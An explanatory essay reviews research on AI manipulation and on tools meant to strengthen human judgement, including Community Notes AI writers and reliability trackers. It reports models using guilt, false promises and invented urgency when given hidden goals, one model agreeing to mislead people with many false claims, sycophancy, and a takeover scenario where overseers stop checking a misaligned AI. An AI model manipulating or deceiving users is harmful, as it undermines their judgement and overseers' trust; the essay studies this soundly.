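*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The experiments covered public policy, investments and health supplements. Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one condition, the researchers told it to use manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the goal without that instruction and told it not to deceive. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments.

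The researchers looked for eight techniques in the policy conversations, including appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only the goal. The second figure is more worrying because it shows that a goal alone can produce some manipulation. However, it doesn't estimate how often manipulation occurs in ordinary use, since most assistants don't have a hidden goal.

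More manipulation didn't reliably mean more success. On policy questions, the two versions of the model changed people's minds about equally often, and both did better than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, and attacks on another group with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have turned to guilt when it was already failing to persuade.

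A company that tested only whether a model is willing to manipulate could therefore worry about clumsy attempts that don't work, and one that tested only whether manipulation succeeds would miss attempts that happened to fail. The list of eight techniques also leaves out flattery and the selective use of facts, so a model could get a perfect score while doing what the truthful version of GPT-4o did in the conspiracy experiment.

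Results in one setting didn't predict results in another. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, and Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. Google DeepMind (2026) says it bases its checks for harmful manipulation on these tests. The company reported that Gemini 3 Pro tried to manipulate more often than earlier models, but saw no evidence that it succeeded more often. Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds of changing someone's mind roughly doubled on average, but the sample was too small, and the margins of error too wide, to show whether the increase was real.

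Tests with simulated users are cheap enough to run on every new model, but experiments with people are more realistic. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* adds two methods: attacks by expert testers and monitoring of real chat logs. Logs offer the most direct view of manipulation that nobody requested, but they are also the hardest for outsiders to get, and readers can't easily tell what the AI left out.

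### Rules about users' own judgement

Companies also publish rules for how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says a model must not steer users towards an agenda of its own, and it counts selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as steering. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to offer balanced perspectives, respect people's right to reach their own conclusions and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. Both companies still let their models write persuasive essays on request.

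As written, these rules cover more than an accuracy rule does, since they address misleading selection and, in Anthropic's case, dependence. The conspiracy experiment gives a rough idea of how well models follow them, although Costello and colleagues didn't design it for that purpose. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to mislead participants. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always agreed, and about four in ten of its claims were false, which is hard to reconcile with a commitment to people's own reasoning.

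The rule about independent thinking is much harder to test, because users can become dependent on a model even when all its answers are correct and balanced. A developer can't detect this dependence from transcripts and would have to test users without the assistant.

A developer may also be reluctant to find out, because an assistant that keeps asking people to think for themselves could lose customers. Publishing the rule at least gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to.

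Researchers who focus on AI takeover also have a reason to care about this rule. A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* expected that people working with very capable AI would be tempted to defer to it on every question of strategy because of its competence rather than its persuasiveness. If that is right, a misaligned AI might not need to manipulate its overseers, because they would already have stopped checking its advice.

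## Building AI tools that strengthen human judgement

However well a company trains its model, its users still have to decide what to believe. "AI for epistemics" is a programme to build AI that helps people and institutions find out what is true. *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*, a write-up of an event with about 40 participants, uses the term for tools for individuals, tools for a whole society and better reasoning inside AI systems. In one small example, the ordinary version of Claude praised a writer's plan for a paper and followed it, while a version set up to flatter less pointed out what the plan had missed.

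### Finding answers and getting people to use them

Finnveden divides the programme into two kinds of work. The first aims to make AI better at reaching correct answers, and to improve this ability faster than its others. The second aims to spread AI's findings and help people trust them neither too little nor too much. Finnveden considers both important but finds projects of the first kind easier to start now.

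The case for the first kind is that AI improves fastest where it gets quick feedback, as in programming, and more slowly in subjects like foreign policy. AI may therefore become very good at building new technology while still poor at predicting what that technology will do. Finnveden suspects, but is not confident, that narrowing this gap would make accidents and misuse less likely.

The second kind is necessary because a correct answer doesn't help people who don't believe it. Finnveden would like independent evaluators to report how often an AI makes false statements and whether it tells different audiences different things. Organizations with different political loyalties could each evaluate the same system, so that most people would trust at least one of the evaluators. Finnveden also warns that a law against AI falsehoods could be used to push a political agenda.

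One reason to start early is that people accept a new method more readily before they know its results. Two political parties might agree to consult an AI forecaster, but they would find it much harder to agree after it had predicted that one party's main policy would fail.

But much early work will soon be obsolete. Finnveden advises against projects that more computing power will make unnecessary, and against those that companies already have strong reasons to pursue. One project that meets both criteria is working out how to train a model only on text written before a certain date, so that researchers can test its forecasts against events it has never read about. This is hard because publishers edit old articles online, and a correction added in 2021 can reveal how events reported in 2019 turned out.

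### Three designs

Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very capable AI, has described what such tools might look like. Its *Design Sketches* (2025) covers tools that help a society judge information, and its *Design Sketches* (2026) covers tools that help people make decisions.

#### Tracking who has been reliable

A television commentator who makes a bold prediction rarely suffers when it fails, because few viewers remember it. A reliability tracker would remember it for them:

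1. The tool collects the commentator's public statements.
2. It picks out specific claims, dates them, and sorts them into facts, predictions and promises.
3. It compares the facts with primary sources, the predictions with what happened, and the promises with what the person did.
4. It gives a separate rating for each type of claim, and lets users see how it scored each one.

Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars. The larger sum might still be worth paying, because a rating needs to cover many claims to be reliable. If a commentator gets 15 of 25 yes-or-no predictions right, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points, so the record is consistent with guessing. With 240 right out of 400, the margin is about 5 points, and guessing would be very unlikely to produce that record.

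People would also try to game the ratings by making only safe predictions or deleting old mistakes. To counter this, Forethought suggests recording who deletes statements and who says anything interesting. It also expects unreliable people to attack the tool, sue its makers or set up rival tools that flatter them. It thinks publishing the scoring method would offer some protection.

#### Tracing a claim to its origin

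A reader who sees five newspapers report that a third of nurses plan to quit may take this as strong evidence. A provenance tool would break each article into separate claims, follow the citations behind them, and show the result as a tree. The reader might find that all five articles lead back to one online poll of 90 nurses. The tool would also look for sources that cite one another in a circle, and would store its findings in a public database where people could challenge them.

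Goldhaber argues in *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century* that AI makes such tracing much more practical, partly because records no longer have to follow one precise format. But errors build up along a chain. If the tool reads each link correctly 95% of the time, it gets a five-link chain entirely right only about 77% of the time. Forethought adds that the full system seems most useful once it covers very many sources, which makes it hard to start. A simple button that checks whether a cited paper supports the sentence citing it, however, would be useful by itself.

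#### An assistant at the moment of decision

Forethought describes two tools that the water manager who asked only for good news could use. The first, "deep briefing", runs on request. It would read the manager's documents, look at what happened to other cities, work out who would gain or lose from each option, and test the options for weaknesses. The manager would get a short brief with the uncertain points marked, and could open any part for more detail.

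The second, a "guardian angel", would run alongside email and other software and, without waiting to be asked, look for signs that its user was about to do something they would regret. Depending on the danger, it might do nothing, show a small mark on the screen, ask a question or give a full warning. Users could also choose to let it alert someone they trust. When the manager approved the last two engineers' retirement, it could ask who would run the plant by hand after they left.

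Forethought thinks developers could build a basic version now, but that it would have to be very reliable, because people would switch off an assistant that interrupted them for no reason.

### A tool already in use

The best-tested tool of this kind writes Community Notes, the short corrections under misleading posts on X. Volunteers propose notes and other volunteers rate them. X began letting outside developers submit AI-written notes in 2025, but only humans rate them, as Young explains in *World's First AI Community Note*.

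X doesn't simply count the votes. Its system estimates all five quantities in this formula from the pattern of ratings:

> expected rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's slant)

Community Notes on X gives a note a high helpfulness score when both left-leaning and right-leaning raters like it, and X shows the note to everyone if the score is high enough. If left-leaning raters like a note and right-leaning raters dislike it, the system attributes the ratings to the note's slant and gives it a low helpfulness score.

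In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built their own AI writer and ran it on X for three months. One model searched for evidence. A second decided whether the post needed a note, and wrote none for 36% of posts because they didn't seem misleading or the evidence was insufficient. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare the writer's 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

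Raters in the political centre and on the left scored the AI's notes about 10 points higher than human notes on a 100-point scale, while raters on the right scored them about 1 point higher. The AI also did slightly better when Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post. Raters praised its sources and neutral language but more often called its notes unnecessary, in many cases because it had tried to correct a joke or an opinion.

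R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined all 24 active AI writers between September 2025 and March 2026. The two studies seem to disagree about how often AI notes succeed:

| Study | What it compared | AI notes shown to the public | Human notes shown to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | One AI writer against people, on posts the AI wrote about | 13.1% | 18.0% |
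| R Street Institute | All AI writers against all human writers | 18.0% | 8.9% |

Timing probably explains much of the result in the first row. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers the helpfulness score. In the second row, the AI writers may have benefited from working only on flagged posts, while people also wrote about posts that few others noticed. The comparison of notes on the same posts is therefore better evidence about quality.

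Neither study checked whether the notes were true. Approval from people who usually disagree is harder to win than ordinary approval, but both sides can make the same mistake. About a quarter of raters who had criticisms called the notes incorrect, whether an AI or a person had written them.

Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI writers produced 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, although X had launched the programme to bring in a wider range of voices. The AI writers' success creates a new problem, since any that share an underlying model could all miss the same falsehoods, and the volunteers who might have caught them may have stopped writing.

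### Objections to the programme

#### Better tools may deepen dependence

An AI tool can help people judge more accurately while they use it without making them better at judging on their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry et al., 2025) followed 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with an AI, and then judged new items alone.

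The AI raised participants' accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points on the items they discussed with it. But their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the AI, fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. Boredom or tiredness could explain part of the decline, since nobody did the whole study without AI, but participants showed no sign of learning to spot fakes.

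Participants whose AI asked guiding questions tended to do better before they got help, and those whose AI gave the answer immediately tended to do worse. Accuracy during the conversations was slightly lower when the AI asked guiding questions, although this could be chance. These are correlations, but if the pattern is real, a company that chose the version with the best immediate results would choose the one that taught people least.

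Supporters can reply that most people will never trace citations, and that a tool that shows its evidence at least lets someone else check it. This is a good argument for tools that trace claims, but a weaker one for a guardian angel, which notices problems so that its user doesn't have to.

#### The same methods can serve persuasion

Forethought suggests training AI to predict which notes readers across the political spectrum will find helpful, so that notes can be published faster. A propagandist could use the same predictions to find wording that neither side would distrust. Forethought calls corrupted versions of its decision tools "fallen angels" because they would constrain or manipulate the people they are supposed to help. For example, an employer could adjust an assistant that warns staff about rash emails so that it also discourages them from reporting misconduct.

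Finnveden proposes seeking methods that help true claims more than false ones, and measuring the difference between how well an AI can persuade people of truths and how well it can persuade them of anything. Finnveden cites an early test in which models were much better at convincing people of true things than of false ones. In the later conspiracy experiments, true claims had almost no such advantage when GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, so developers can't assume that a more capable model will be more persuasive when it argues for the truth.

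#### People may not want them

Forethought accepts that most people won't look for these tools, and that those who would gain most from examining their own thinking may be the least willing to start. It worries particularly about leaders of governments and AI companies, whose blind spots affect everyone else.

Its main solution is to reach people without asking them to adopt anything. Hardly anyone looks at weather satellite data, but millions get better forecasts because of it. Journalists could likewise use a provenance tool on behalf of their readers, and officials on behalf of their ministers. This approach is also cheaper. In 2025, Forethought estimated that a note on a post would cost 1 to 10 cents, however many people read it. Checking every sentence that one person reads for misleading rhetoric would cost at least $1 an hour, and perhaps hundreds of dollars.

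Distrust of these tools is harder to avoid. A reader told Forethought that a lot depends on whether people trust the models not to be subtly biased. An author agreed, and suggested public tests of bias, flattery and manipulation. Such tests would help only if doubters trusted whoever ran them, which is why Finnveden wants people from different political camps to do the checking.

#### AI may soon build them anyway

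Paying people to build these tools now might be a waste if AI will soon do most research and programming, because anyone with enough computing power could then build them in weeks. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, published in April 2026, accepts this forecast but argues that developers will still find it hard to obtain computing power, get people to trust the right tools, and tell whether a tool's answers are true.

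People can check an AI tool's weather forecasts fairly easily, but it is very hard to tell whether its answers to philosophical questions are true. In subjects where answers are hard to check, automated research could quickly produce a powerful tool that misleads its users in ways nobody can detect.

People could also come to trust the wrong tool. A mediocre early product might become popular, recommend itself over its rivals, and be very hard to displace. This problem could get worse for tools that track misinformation as they become cheaper to build. Building a good one now takes editorial judgement, which responsible organisations tend to have more of, but soon it may mainly take computing power, which anyone can buy.

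Forethought therefore favours work that AI can't speed up much, such as collecting examples of wise decisions or recording how researchers argue. It also wants open systems that outsiders can audit, and suggests that organisations with good motives but little money test other people's tools instead of building their own. It still supports releasing some early versions, because if careful people hold back, somebody else's product will come first.

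### Why researchers focused on takeover might support this work

Finnveden thinks most of the risk of AI takeover comes from "unforced errors". Hardly any powerful people want AI to take over, but many underestimate the danger. If people had accurate beliefs about it, Finnveden's estimate of the chance of takeover would more than halve. This assumes that everyone who matters is well informed, so a tool that informed a few officials would achieve only a small part of that reduction.

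A more ambitious hope is that AI advisers will warn against the race itself. Companies are moving towards letting AI design its own successors, which could make AI far more capable before anyone knows how to control it. If boards and ministers routinely asked AI where their decisions might lead, an honest adviser with good judgement should recognise this danger and recommend slowing down. Dai has suggested that AI with enough strategic ability might even help people arrange a pause. This would offer a way out of the race for someone who expects the next few generations of AI to be roughly aligned but doubts that later ones will be.

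Like Greenblatt's argument from good advice, this argument depends on leaders asking for advice and listening to it. It also depends on AI advisers giving the warning. AI companies would profit from training their models not to criticise AI development, and a sycophantic model may not mention the danger to an ambitious chief executive.

Advisers may also disagree. If five companies use different advisers, each with an independent 80% chance of recommending a pause, all five will hear that recommendation only about a third of the time. A company that would pause if everyone did may keep racing because it expects a rival to do so. One adviser trusted by all five would make agreement easier, but any mistake it made would mislead them all.

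Dai also worries that the warning may come too late, because AI has been improving rapidly at mathematics and programming but far more slowly at philosophy and long-term strategy, where feedback is poor. A second worry is that improving AI's judgement in those subjects might require making it better at learning from little data, which would make it more dangerous in other ways. Supporters hope to avoid this danger by improving the tools and processes around the model, such as structured debates and shared records of evidence. They consider a database that traces claims to their origin safer to build than a more capable model.

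### How to judge whether a tool works

AI now makes working demonstrations so easy to build that they prove very little. Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* quotes an organiser asking what evidence would show that a tool improves people's thinking and isn't just fun to play with.

Evaluators can test a tool on questions with known answers by giving one group the tool and another group an ordinary chatbot or search engine, then comparing how many questions each group gets right. They could test a briefing tool on past decisions, giving it only the documents available at the time. For forecasts more than a year ahead, Finnveden suggests first learning which kinds of argument lead people to accurate forecasts over 1 to 12 months, then relying on those. This assumes that the same kinds of argument work over longer periods, which nobody can check quickly.

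**Performance when the tool is missing or wrong.** Testing how people perform without the tool requires a comparison group that never had it, which Rani and colleagues' study lacked. Their study also provides little evidence about how people perform when the tool is wrong, because they had removed the news items that their AI misjudged. Finnveden proposes having a team make an AI's advice as subtly misleading as possible, to see whether the people it advises notice.

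The results can show how reliable a tool has to be to help its users. Suppose people answer 70% of questions correctly on their own, 90% when the tool is right and 30% when it is wrong. The tool helps them only if it is right more than two-thirds of the time. If they caught more of its errors and scored 50% when it was wrong, it would only have to be right more than half the time. Teaching users to notice mistakes can therefore help as much as making the tool more accurate.

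**Use by people who didn't already agree** is one test of a tool, because a tool that only confirms what its users believe can become popular without correcting anybody. Community Notes builds this test into its voting, which showed that the AI's advantage almost disappeared among right-leaning raters. For a tool that advises officials, evaluators could count how often someone changed their plan after an unwelcome brief and then used the tool again.
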